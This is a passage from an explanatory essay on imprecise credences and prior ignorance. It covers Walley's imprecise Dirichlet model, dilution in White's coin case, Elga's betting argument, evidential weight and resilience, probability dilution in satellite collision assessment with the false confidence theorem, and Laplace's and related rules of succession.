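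The extreme case is the vacuous state, in which every claim that could be true or false has a probability interval from 0 to 1. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) explains that Walley proved this is the only coherent way to meet two requirements. The first is the symmetry behind the principle of indifference. The second is the embedding principle, which says that a claim's probability shouldn't depend on which list of possibilities it appears in. France's interval is 0 to 1 whether the list has two items or three, so Keynes's contradiction does not arise.

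Giving every claim the interval from 0 to 1 is much like giving every claim Norton's single value, but Norton objects to the probability functions behind the interval. If every claim is swapped with its negation, the interval stays the same, but the functions may no longer be probability functions. For example, a function that gives three exclusive possibilities 1/3 each would then give them 2/3 each, for a total of 2. How serious this objection is depends on whether the functions are meant to describe a state of mind or are only a device for working out the intervals.

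### Why the vacuous state cannot learn

Evidence can't move a person out of the vacuous state. Suppose they get 20 bits of evidence for a claim. A prior of 50% rises to about 99.9999%, but the set also contains a prior of one in a trillion, about 40 bits below even odds, which rises only to about one in a million. However strong the evidence is, some prior in the set is low enough to cancel it, and another is high enough to cancel any evidence against the claim. The interval therefore stays at 0 to 1.

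In *Ignorance and the Expressiveness of Single- and Set-Valued Probability Models of Belief*, Snow (1994) calls this "invincible ignorance" because only conclusive evidence could overcome it. The obvious remedy is to exclude the most extreme priors. If no prior for a claim is below 1%, a likelihood ratio of 99 raises even the lowest to at least 50%.

But somebody has to choose that minimum probability, and the evidence required can be too great when there are many possibilities. A hundred exclusive possibilities can't all have a minimum above 1%, so we would need a likelihood ratio of at least 99 before every prior in the set made one possibility as likely as all the others together. Snow expected many people to be convinced by less. He therefore uses a separate set for each possibility, with a minimum for that possibility alone. The evidence needed then no longer depends on the number of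 possibilities, but it still depends on the minimum.

### Walley's model for repeated trials

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model uses a set of Dirichlet priors for repeated trials. The set initially gives an outcome a probability interval of 0 to 1, which narrows as trials accumulate. Each prior works as if we had already seen s imaginary trials, a fraction t of which had the outcome. The number s is fixed, but t takes every value between 0 and 1. If the outcome then occurs n times in N real trials, each prior gives it a probability of (n + st)/(N + s) on the next trial. Across all values of t, these probabilities range from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s).

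Suppose that s is 2 and the outcome never occurs. The interval then runs from 0 to 2/(N + 2), which is 0 to 1 before any trials and 0 to 1/6 after ten. Its upper end keeps falling as the trials continue:

| Trials without an occurrence | Upper end if s = 1 | Upper end if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 1/51 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 1/501 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500,000 |

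The lower end is zero in every row, so a very low probability is compatible with the trials in each one. But someone who claims that the probability is very low needs enough trials to make the upper end very low too. With s = 2, the upper end falls to one in a million after about two million trials without an occurrence.

The model also avoids the partition problem. Under a common single prior that treats k outcomes alike, an outcome that hasn't occurred in ten trials has a probability of 1/(10 + k). That is 1/12 if we distinguish two outcomes and 1/20 if we distinguish ten. With s = 2, Walley's interval is 0 to 1/6 in both cases.

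The answer also depends on the model, which assumes that the trials are independent and that the chance of the outcome stays the same. It depends on s too, which people usually set to 1 or 2. With s = 20, the upper end would still be 2/3 after ten trials, and nothing in the trials shows which value of s is right. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2007), in *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, point out that fixing s already assumes something about the underlying chances. Walley called such a state near-ignorance because we know nothing about which outcome will come next but have restricted how the chances might be distributed.

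### When observations can be wrong

Near-ignorance allows learning only under a condition that real data rarely meet. Suppose we want to know what share of a population has a disease, and our test can give both false positives and false negatives. Piatti and colleagues proved that if we start from near-ignorance, our interval for the probability that the next person is ill stays at 0 to 1, however many people we test.

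To see why, suppose that ten people all test positive, and that the test wrongly gives a healthy person a positive result once in a hundred times. If almost nobody had the disease, the probability of ten positives would be about one in 10²⁰, so the results are strong evidence that the disease is more common. But the set contains a prior that gives this only one chance in 10³⁰, and after the ten results that prior still makes it almost certain that the disease is extremely rare. More positive results would eventually outweigh that prior, but the set always contains a more extreme one. Walley's original model can learn because it assumes a perfect test, with which even one positive result would be impossible if nobody were ill.

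The general theorem covers any data that would have had some chance of occurring whatever the true shares were, given a technical continuity condition. If the priors were completely vacuous about a quantity, the posteriors are too. This holds for any error rate above zero, however small. With a single prior, by contrast, an error rate of one in a million would make almost no difference to the answer.

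In practice, people who use Walley's model treat their observations as perfect, and have obtained useful results in several applications. Piatti and colleagues call this a paradox that still needs explaining. In preliminary experiments, they found that learning becomes possible if they exclude priors that are too close to certainty, but they had no principled way to decide how close is too close. Snow's minimum has the same problem. To learn anything, we have to rule out some priors before seeing the data, and if we are completely ignorant, we have no grounds for doing so.

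Another option is to stop using Bayes' rule. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, also starts with a probability range of 0 to 1 for every hypothesis about an unknown quantity. The basic method then needs only the data and a statistical model that gives the probability of the data for each possible value of the quantity. It produces imprecise probabilities with guaranteed error rates over repeated samples, so it seldom strongly supports a false hypothesis.

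Martin avoids ordinary probabilities mainly because of a 2019 theorem by Balch and colleagues. It applies to any method that turns data into a probability distribution over a continuous quantity. However high a probability and frequency we choose, short of 100%, there is some false hypothesis to which the method assigns at least that probability at least that often. For example, if a rod is exactly 10 centimetres long, the hypothesis that its length differs from 10 centimetres by more than a billionth of a centimetre is false. Yet after any ordinary measurement, that hypothesis gets a probability close to 1 and the truth gets a tiny one.

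A Bayesian can reply that the low probability was reasonable, because any equally narrow range would also have received a low probability, and nearly all of those ranges would have been wrong. Martin responds that the theorem also affects hypotheses that look much less contrived, and that narrow hypotheses can be true. Both sides can agree that the range containing the rod's length received a low probability because it was narrow, not because the measurement was evidence against it.

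### White's coin

Imprecise credences have an odd consequence called dilation, in which evidence turns a precise credence into a vague one. The philosopher Roger White published the best-known example in 2009. Suppose we know nothing about a claim, p, so our interval for it is 0 to 1. White knows whether p is true. He paints over a fair coin so that we can't tell which side is heads, then writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "p" facing up. It landed heads only if p is true, and tails only if p is false, so under imprecise credences our credence in heads goes from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1.

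Before the toss, every function in our set gives heads a probability of 1/2. Consider a function that gives p a probability of x. The probability that p is true and the coin lands heads is x/2, and the probability that p is false and it lands tails is (1 − x)/2. The coin shows "p" in both cases, so the probability of seeing "p" is 1/2. Once we see "p", the probability of heads is x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x. Since x takes every value from 0 to 1 across the set, our credence in heads goes from exactly 1/2 to an interval from 0 to 1. If the coin had shown "not p", the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which gives the same interval.

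So we know before looking that we will lose our precise credence in heads, whatever we see. This seems to conflict with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which says roughly that if we know what we will believe once we have learned more, we should believe it now. Losing the precise credence could also make us avoid free information. Before looking, a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails has positive expected value under every function. After looking, it has positive expected value under only some of them, so a cautious person might turn it down and might even pay not to look. Someone who gave p a precise probability of 1/2 would have none of these problems.

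Joyce replied that the two intervals look alike but describe different beliefs. If we see "p", the coin landed heads exactly when p is true, and if we see "not p", it landed heads exactly when p is false. Each function in the set gives heads a probability of x in one case and 1 − x in the other. These average 1/2, so each function satisfies Reflection. Joyce also thought the change reasonable, because seeing "p" links the coin, whose chances we knew, to a claim we know little about.

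Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this isn't enough, because Joyce's account still leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection. Defenders of imprecise credences must then either give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept a precise credence in White's case. Joyce's calculation shows that no individual function misuses the evidence, but Reflection is about what a person believes, which on Joyce's own account is given by the whole set. The size of the problem depends on how vague our credence in p was. If our interval for p had been 0.45 to 0.55, our credence in heads would have spread only to that range.

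### Elga's bets

Even if imprecise credences make sense as beliefs, we need some way to act on them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that no way of doing so is satisfactory. Suppose we know that someone will offer us two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it seems irrational to refuse both.

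Someone with a precise credence in H who cares only about the money and values each dollar equally would not refuse both bets. If H has a probability of p, Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average, which is positive if p is below 0.6. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions. But suppose our interval for H is 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is then worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet's value is positive for some probabilities in the interval and negative for others, so a rule that obliges us to take a bet only when its value is positive across the whole interval allows us to refuse A and then refuse B.

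Other rules have their own problems, which show up when we change the prizes so that each bet wins $10 or loses $15. Taking both then guarantees a loss of $5. The table applies four rules to each bet separately, with the same interval of 0.1 to 0.8:

| Rule | Win $15 or lose $10 | Win $10 or lose $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow only unanimous verdicts | May refuse both | May take both |
| Judge each bet by its lowest value | Refuse both | Refuse both |
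| Judge each bet by its highest value | Take both | Take both |
| Use the midpoint, 0.45 | Take both | Refuse both |

The midpoint gives sensible answers in both columns, but only because it is a precise probability. Someone who always used it would act exactly like a person with a credence of 0.45, and the rest of the interval would not affect their decisions.

A natural reply is to choose a plan for both bets instead of judging each one separately. Taking both is certain to leave us $5 better off than refusing both, so it has the higher expected value under every probability function, and even under the unanimity rule we may not plan to refuse both. Elga objects that this makes the second choice depend on the first. If we had refused A, we would have to take B, but someone offered only B could refuse it, even though the bet and the evidence are the same. Defenders can accept this, since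 people often have reasons to carry out a plan they have made. Elga's argument is therefore strong against anyone who judges each choice in isolation, but weaker against someone who considers the whole sequence.

### The case against always having a best guess

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that the general arguments for always having a precise credence fail. When asked whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely, we can sometimes answer "none of the above". The paper is written mainly for people who want to do as much good as possible and who often put numbers on very uncertain claims. It doesn't try to show how vague our beliefs on any particular subject should be.

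One of those arguments is that we can always name a number if forced. DiGiovanni replies that this shows which number we would pick under pressure, not that our evidence supports it over nearby numbers. We can treat the intuition behind the number as one more piece of evidence and still have an imprecise credence.

Another suggestion is to average the functions in the set. But we would then need weights, and the reasons for choosing particular weights may be just as unclear. Equal weights bring back the partition problem, because the result depends on which quantity we average. Suppose an event needs two independent steps, each with a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The event's probability is then between 0.04 and 0.64, with a midpoint of 0.34. If we instead multiply the midpoints of the two steps, we get 0.25.

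A frequent objection to imprecise credences is that they replace one arbitrary number with two, since the ends of an interval are no easier to justify than a single probability. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends are often vague and treats the interval as a rough model of a belief that has no exact boundaries. On this view, an interval makes our beliefs less arbitrary but not perfectly principled. The defence is fair, but it also means we shouldn't read much into whether an interval ends at 0.6 or 0.65.

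The most serious problem with imprecise credences is that they can leave us with little guidance. In 2020 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen compared a charity that distributes bednets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. Bednets could affect population growth, which would have many consequences in the distant future that are hard to weigh up. The malaria charity might therefore be worse overall under some reasonable probability functions, and the unanimity rule would then allow us to give to either. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject imprecise credences. DiGiovanni answers that we can still choose for other reasons, such as a duty to address moral atrocities that are happening now, which would favour working to end factory farming. The rule also gives clear guidance about ordinary goals, since no reasonable probability function implies that wandering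 into the road is safer than staying on the pavement.

Defenders of precise numbers also point to skilled forecasters, whose exact probabilities for geopolitical events do clearly better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts that these numbers contain information, so someone who gave very wide intervals for such events would lose some of it. But we don't know how well these forecasters can predict the distant future, and their record doesn't support unlimited precision even for the questions it covers. If their forecasts were informative to two decimal places, we could take the difference between 0.30 and 0.31 seriously, but we would still have no reason to trust a best guess of one in ten thousand over one in a thousand, because both round to 0.00.

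## How much information stands behind a number

People who prefer single probabilities can still describe their ignorance by reporting how much evidence each probability is based on. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed this in 1878. He imagined someone who hides a bean taken at random from a large bag, then tries to judge its colour by drawing other beans and putting them back. After one white bean and one black one, the hidden bean seems about equally likely to be either colour, but the next few draws could easily change that. After a thousand draws, about half of them white, the probability is still about 50%, and a few more draws will hardly affect it. Peirce concluded that "not one number but two are requisite", one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it.

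### Weight and resilience

Keynes called the second quantity weight in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but any relevant evidence adds weight. If two strong pieces of evidence cancel each other out, the probability stays the same but the weight increases. (Good later used "weight of evidence" to mean the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.) Keynes had no general way to measure weight, and he was perplexed about whether it should affect our decisions when two probabilities are equal.

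Around 1980, the philosopher Brian Skyrms worked with resilience, a property that is easier to measure. Resilience is how little new evidence would change a probability. To find it, we list some facts we might learn, work out the probability after each one, and look at the biggest change. James Joyce, the defender of imprecise credences, later connected resilience to the amount of evidence by arguing that more evidence tends to make credences more stable.

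More evidence can make a probability less resilient. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a woman learns that only carriers of a certain gene, one person in 500, get it. Her own probability of getting the disease is still one in a thousand, but a single genetic test could now move it to 50% or to almost zero. We therefore have to say which new evidence a probability is resilient to.

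### Two ways to reach one in a million

The difference in information behind two equal probabilities is easiest to calculate for an event that might occur on each of many similar trials, such as a certain fault on a flight. We don't know the chance of the fault per flight, so we spread our credence over the possible chances from 0 to 1. A Beta distribution is convenient for this. Its height at a chance of x is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹, where a and b are positive numbers that set its shape. Beta(1, 1) is flat, and raising b shifts the curve towards a chance of 0.

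The probability of the event on the next trial is the average of the curve, a/(a + b). To update the curve, we add 1 to a each time the event occurs and 1 to b each time it doesn't. So a and b work like counts of imaginary trials, and their sum plays the same role as s in Walley's model.

Beta(1, 999999) and Beta(0.001, 999.999) both have an average of exactly one in a million. The first is worth a million imaginary trials and the second only a thousand, so they respond very differently to real ones:

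| Evidence | Beta(1, 999999) | Beta(0.001, 999.999) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One trial, in which the event occurs | about 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 trials without the event | about 1 in 1,001,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 trials without the event | about 1 in 2,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

One occurrence doubles the first probability and multiplies the second by a thousand. The second curve puts more than 99% of the credence on chances below one in a million, mostly far below. The rest is on chances around one in a thousand, which account for nearly all of the average. Someone with this curve thinks the fault almost certainly never happens, but that if it does, it isn't especially rare. Seeing it once practically rules out the first possibility.

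The two people would accept the same bets on the next flight, but they disagree about longer periods. The first gives a 50% probability to at least one fault in the next million flights, and the second gives it only about 0.7%. Both still expect one fault on average, because the second person expects about 145 faults if there are any. An insurer who knew only that each of them had said "one in a million" could not work out the probability either would give to a fault in the next million flights.

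### Whether a probability should tell us how much is known

Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't have to describe how much anyone knows. He thinks neither vaccines nor drinking monkey blood causes autism. He has dozens of excellent studies on vaccines, while his evidence on monkey blood is that nobody has ever proposed the link and "it would be weird if it were true". If he gives each a 0.001% probability of causing autism, he doesn't think the figures should have to show how much work went into them. Ordinary language doesn't show this either, since a philosopher of religion and a teenager can both say "I'm not sure" about God, and anyone who wants to know what is behind the answer can ask.

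Alexander is right that the two figures can be equal and that neither is a mistake. But the same new evidence should change them by different amounts, because under Bayes' rule equal priors lead to different posteriors when the likelihood ratios differ. Suppose a new study reports a link, and that such studies report a link one time in twenty when none exists. If monkey blood did cause autism, a first study might have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the likelihood ratio is 16 and the probability rises from 0.001% to 0.016%. If vaccines caused autism even though dozens of good studies had found nothing, the effect would have to be one that such studies nearly always miss. A new study might then have only a 6% chance of reporting a link, so the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises from 0.001% to 0.0012%.

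If nobody asks about the weight, we lose this information about how quickly to change our minds, and we can't tell where more research would be useful. Another vaccine study would probably change the vaccine figure little, while a cheap first study could change the other figure a good deal, though that would be useful only if someone cared about the answer. Alexander's advice to ask works only while the person who made the estimate is available. Once someone copies a figure into a longer calculation, a guess looks the same as a measurement, as happened with Turing's 1 in 500 and 1 in 676.

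Alexander objects to demands for "meta-probabilities", which he thinks are well defined only in certain toy situations. The aircraft example is arguably one of them, because it has repeated trials with a fixed chance, unlike a landing on Mars before 2050. But a forecaster can still convey the resilience of a Mars estimate without a Beta distribution, by naming two or three events that would change their probability and saying how far each would move it.

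### When ignorance makes the number low

A lack of information can also produce a low probability by itself. Satellite operators regularly encounter this when they track other objects in orbit to see whether any will pass dangerously close. They treat the error in the predicted positions as a bell curve and calculate how much of the curve falls within the collision zone. They do this in a plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion, so only two directions matter.

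Suppose the typical error (the standard deviation) is s in each direction, and the objects collide if they pass within their combined radius, R. If the tracking data predict that they will meet exactly, the probability of a collision is

1 − exp(−R²/2s²)

With a combined radius R of 10 metres, the calculated probability of a collision is about 0.39 when the tracking error s is 10 metres, 0.00005 when s is a kilometre, and 0.0000005 when s is 10 kilometres. Once s is much larger than R, making the tracking ten times worse makes a collision look a hundred times less likely, because the same probability is spread over a larger area and less of it falls on the small disc in which the objects collide.

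Engineers call this probability dilution. If the tracking predicts a miss, the probability of a collision first rises as the error grows, then falls. The table compares a predicted direct hit with a predicted miss of one kilometre, again for a combined radius of 10 metres:

| Typical error in each direction | Predicted direct hit | Predicted miss of 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 39% | practically zero |
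| 100 m | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 10²⁴ |
| 260 m | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 1 km | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 10 km | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |

In the right-hand column, errors of 260 metres and 10 kilometres give almost the same probability. With the 260-metre error, the probability is low because the tracking shows that the objects will probably miss. With the 10-kilometre error, it would be just as low even if the tracking had predicted a direct hit.

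*Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman) compares this to two cars in a large car park. If we know they are at opposite ends, we can be confident they aren't next to each other. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, we should still think it unlikely that they are next to each other, but only because any two cars seldom are. In the second case, better information could easily change our minds.

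### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that dilution is dangerous because it always makes a collision look unlikely. If the position error is ten times the two objects' combined radius, an operator will always calculate a probability of at least 99.5% that they will miss each other, even when they are about to collide. Errors this large are normal, since satellites are a few metres across and position errors are usually hundreds of metres.

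Their theorem, which led Martin to avoid ordinary probabilities, generalises this, and the 10-centimetre rod shows why it holds. Suppose we measure the rod with a typical error of one millimetre and start with a flat prior. Our posterior is then a bell curve that is never higher than about 0.4 per millimetre. A range 0.0025 millimetres wide around the true length therefore gets a probability of at most 0.1%, and the false claim that the length is outside it gets at least 99.9%, whatever the reading is.

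The general proof follows the same steps. For any frequency below 100%, there is a height that the posterior curve stays below at least that often. A small enough region around the truth gets almost no probability under any curve below that height. Nearly all the probability therefore goes to the false claim that the truth lies outside the region. More data would make the curve taller, but a smaller region would then work.

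The theorem doesn't show that anyone cares about these false claims, and we can't construct the region without already knowing the truth. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) accepts that the mere existence of such claims may not be a serious concern.

According to Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, the claims prone to false confidence include, roughly, those that place the truth outside a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. "The satellites will miss" is such a claim, because it places their separation outside a disc. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, find that the more extreme cases tend to involve a single quantity calculated from several uncertain ones by a non-linear formula. The distance between two satellites is such a quantity.

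Balch and colleagues blame the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Poor tracking gives us little reason to believe there will be a collision, and the rule turns this into a strong belief that there won't be one. They would rather leave some belief uncommitted, as people with imprecise credences do.

### Bayesian replies

A Bayesian can answer that the low probability is correct. Commenters on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post that applies the theorem to other subjects, point out that any given pair of satellites very rarely collides, so someone who knows almost nothing about two satellites should think a collision unlikely. An operator also can't expect to feel safer by throwing data away. If their initial estimate is one in two million, they should expect better tracking to lower it almost every time and, very occasionally, to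 raise it close to certainty. Poor tracking leaves the estimate near where it started.

The two sides are also counting different things. Balch and colleagues take a pair of objects that is certain to collide and ask how often poor tracking would give a reassuring figure, which is nearly always. A Bayesian takes all the pairs with a reassuring figure and asks how many of them collide, which is hardly any. Both answers can be true because collisions are rare, so a method that gives almost every pair a reassuring figure will usually be right even if it fails to detect the collisions that do happen.

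The Bayesian's count is reliable only if the prior matches how often different distances occur. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) states that there is no false confidence when the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. But the standard collision calculation uses a flat prior, which gives equal areas of the plane equal probability. In *Space Oddity?* (2021), Elkantassi and Davison object that on an infinite plane this amounts to believing in advance that the other object will pass infinitely far away. They regard dilution as the ordinary behaviour of an estimate made from noisy data, and prefer to estimate the distance itself and test whether it is large enough to be safe.

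A flat prior is easier to defend over an area a few kilometres across, because debris doesn't steer towards or away from satellites. The evidence so far is limited. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman combined the calculated collision probabilities for each of two satellites from 2021 to 2024 and compared the results with a model of how much debris passes through similar orbits. If the flat prior made collisions look too unlikely, the combined figures should have been lower than the model's. One was about the same, and the other was much higher. This gives no sign that the usual figures are too low overall, but it doesn't vindicate the flat prior, because the model could also be wrong.

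Some statisticians want to keep a single probability-like curve but build it differently. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated satellites that would barely collide, passing 1.99 units apart with a combined radius of 2. As the noise increased, the average Bayesian probability of a miss rose. A confidence distribution, which is designed to have fixed error rates over repeated samples, gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only about 5% of the time.

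In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) accept that this method works for the question operators ask, which is whether the distance is below a limit. But they found that it fails for other questions. When the true distance was 2, it tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was at most 1.5 or at least 2.5.

A likelihood ratio can also rest on little information, as in another example from the original post. Rootclaim, a group that publishes probabilistic analyses of disputed events, counted one genetic feature of the COVID-19 virus as 20 times more probable if the virus came from a laboratory. This relied on a guess that researchers adding such a feature would do it in the observed way 10% of the time. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* objects that the true frequency could be one in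 a thousand for all anyone knows. A Bayesian can defend 10% as an average over the frequencies they consider possible. But the factor of 20 is then no better supported than the guess, and data from a few real cases could change it greatly.

### What satellite operators do

NASA's collision-avoidance team presumes that two objects will miss each other, and recommends a manoeuvre only when reliable data put the probability of a collision above 1 in 10,000. If the objects have a combined radius of 10 metres and the typical prediction error is more than about 707 metres, the probability can't reach that threshold, even when the predicted paths lead to a direct hit.

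Hejduk and colleagues, who worked on NASA's programme, don't treat such low figures as proof of safety. They classify a probability below the threshold as "safe" when the tracking is good, but as "no conclusion" when dilution has lowered it. In both cases they recommend leaving the satellite where it is. Manoeuvres interrupt a satellite's work and can go wrong, for instance if a thruster sticks. Operators also already accept a much larger risk from debris too small to track. Hejduk and colleagues cite estimates that about 95% of the pieces large enough to destroy a satellite are too small to track.

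This decision depends on costs, and the usual alternatives are more cautious. The engineer Salvatore Alfano suggested shrinking the assumed error until the probability of a collision reaches its maximum, then using that maximum to decide whether to act. Balch and colleagues proposed drawing an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with high confidence, and manoeuvring whenever two ellipsoids overlap. With ellipsoids four standard deviations in size, this would limit the chance of a collision to about 0.23%, if the error model is right.

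Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, counted how often these rules would call for action, using NASA's records from October 2018 to December 2023. The figures below are yearly averages per satellite for decisions made one day ahead, and the ellipsoid rule is a simplified version with three standard deviations:

| Type of event | Orbits at 600–800 km | Orbits at 350–500 km |
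|---|---|---|
| Probability above 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Probability below 1 in 10,000, but with a peak above it | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Ellipsoid overlaps the collision zone | 78 | 247 |

Adding Alfano's rule would roughly double the number of alarms in the higher orbits, and Hejduk and Snow think operators could manage that. They consider the ellipsoid rule unworkable because it would mean more than one manoeuvre a week even in those orbits.

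Operators can often get more information before they have to decide. They usually discover a close approach about seven days ahead and decide about two days ahead, and new tracking data arrives several times a day in between. As the error shrinks, a diluted probability typically rises for a while, then drops sharply if the objects are going to miss.

Sometimes the tracking is still poor when the decision is due, so the threshold misses some real collisions. Morris and colleagues used the errors in NASA's records one day ahead to estimate that the threshold would catch 71% of direct hits by tracked objects for the Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. They also describe a test that presumes a collision unless the data are strong evidence against one. This test would catch 99.99% of direct hits, but preliminary work by NASA's team suggests that it would require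 about eight times as many manoeuvres.

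## Setting priors over kinds of things never observed

The shape of a Beta distribution determines how quickly a probability responds to evidence, but we have to choose that shape before the first trial. This is hardest for kinds of things nobody has observed. The right method depends on whether we know which property to look for but not how common it is, cannot list the possibilities, have studied similar classes of things, or do not know a rate to within ten orders of magnitude.

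### A known property with an unknown frequency

Suppose explorers discover a new species of beetle and want to know whether the next one they catch can fly. They have no idea what share of these beetles can fly, so they spread their credence evenly over every share from 0 to 1. Laplace took this approach, and *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) follows its history into the twentieth century.

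If the share of beetles that can fly is p, the probability that n beetles in a row can all fly is pⁿ. The average of pⁿ over all values of p is 1/(n + 1), and for n + 1 beetles it is 1/(n + 2). The probability that the next beetle can fly, given that the first n could, is the second average divided by the first, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If only r of the n could fly, a similar calculation gives (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This equals the share of fliers in the sample after adding two imaginary beetles, one that can fly and one that can't.

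The rule also holds when the number of beetles is finite. In 1799 Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier derived it for balls drawn from an urn without putting them back. If every possible number of black balls in the urn is equally probable, the total number of balls doesn't affect the prediction for the next one.

Spreading credence evenly over shares is still a choice of partition. We could instead give every sequence of results the same probability. Ten beetles can produce 1,024 sequences of "can fly" and "can't fly", so each would get 1/1,024. This makes learning impossible, even though it looks just as even-handed. After 98 flying beetles, the probability that the next one can fly would still be 1/2, while Laplace's rule gives 99%.

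Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* defends Laplace's choice. The chance of flying helps to explain the sequence, and Huemer argues that we should apply the principle of indifference to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. This defence works only if chances govern events. If laws and causes merely summarise what happens, as David Hume thought, then the sequences are more basic, and Huemer's principle favours the prior that prevents us from learning from experience. But a simpler objection to that prior is that it gives the same probabilities as a coin that we are certain is fair, so anyone who adopts it is in the position of Lindley's scientist, who could never be persuaded that a coin was biased.

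The imaginary beetles could also count for less. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, sets out a general rule that the philosopher W. E. Johnson derived. With t possible kinds, a kind that has turned up r times in n trials has a probability of (r + α)/(n + tα) on the next trial, where α is the number of imaginary observations of each kind. Laplace's rule has α = 1. Jeffreys's method, applied to a chance instead of a length of time, gives α = 1/2. A prior named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane has α = 0. If every beetle so far has been able to fly, the probability that the next one can't is:

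| Beetles seen, all able to fly | Laplace | Jeffreys | Haldane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | undefined |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/22 | 0 |

Haldane's prior spreads credence evenly over the log-odds of p. The area under its curve is infinite, so it gives no probability for the first beetle. After a single flying beetle, it gives a probability of zero that the next is flightless, which breaks Cromwell's rule. The choice of prior matters less once both kinds have been observed. If 10 of the first 100 beetles can't fly, the three priors give probabilities of 0.108, 0.104 and 0.100 that the next one can't either.

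Laplace's flat prior also assigns zero probability to general laws, such as "all beetles of this species can fly". The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan calculated that after 100 uniform cases, the odds are still 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being the same. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a remedy that Haldane published in 1932, which is separate from the prior in the table. It gives the law a probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over the possible shares of beetles that can fly. After we observe n beetles that can all fly, the probability that the next one can't is 1/(n + 2)². For ten beetles that is 1/144, compared with 1/12 under Laplace's rule.

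Most of that reduction comes from giving the law a prior probability of one half. If we had given it 1%, the probability of an exception after ten beetles would be about 0.075, only slightly below Laplace's 0.083. Haldane's method therefore suits cases where we have some reason to expect a law.

A single observation can also be very misleading. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine someone who was born in Wales, has spent her whole life in a cell and knows nothing about the populations of countries. With a flat prior, her birthplace should raise her probability that Wales has more people than the United States from 1/2 to 3/4. A prisoner born in Monaco would reach the same 3/4 for Monaco. Both have calculated correctly, and most prisoners who reasoned this way would favour the right country, because few people are born in Monaco. Anyone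 who knows anything else about the two countries can easily correct the error.

Before any observations, Laplace's rule assigns a probability of 1/2 to any property. That may be acceptable for a beetle's ability to fly, but we know enough about eggs to assign a much lower probability to the claim that the beetle lays cubic ones.

### Kinds that nobody has named

Johnson's rule requires knowing t, the number of possible kinds, but naturalists entering an unexplored forest don't know it. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in 1764, had already noticed this problem. He wrote that if we throw a solid with an unknown number of sides, the first throw shows only that it has the side that came up.

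De Morgan's 1838 solution was to add one more category for everything that hasn't appeared yet. If the naturalists knew of t kinds beforehand and have caught n animals, the next animal belongs to a new kind with probability 1/(n + t + 1). Zabell shows that drawing from an urn produces these probabilities. The urn starts with one black ball and one ball of a different colour for each known kind. After each draw, we put the ball back and add another of the same colour, or one of a new colour if the ball was black.

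The modern version lets the black ball have any weight, θ, and doesn't need a list of known kinds. It follows from Johnson's rule if we let the number of possible kinds, t, grow without limit while α shrinks, so that tα stays equal to θ. After n animals:

- a kind seen r times has a probability of r/(θ + n) of being next;
- all the unseen kinds together have a probability of θ/(θ + n).

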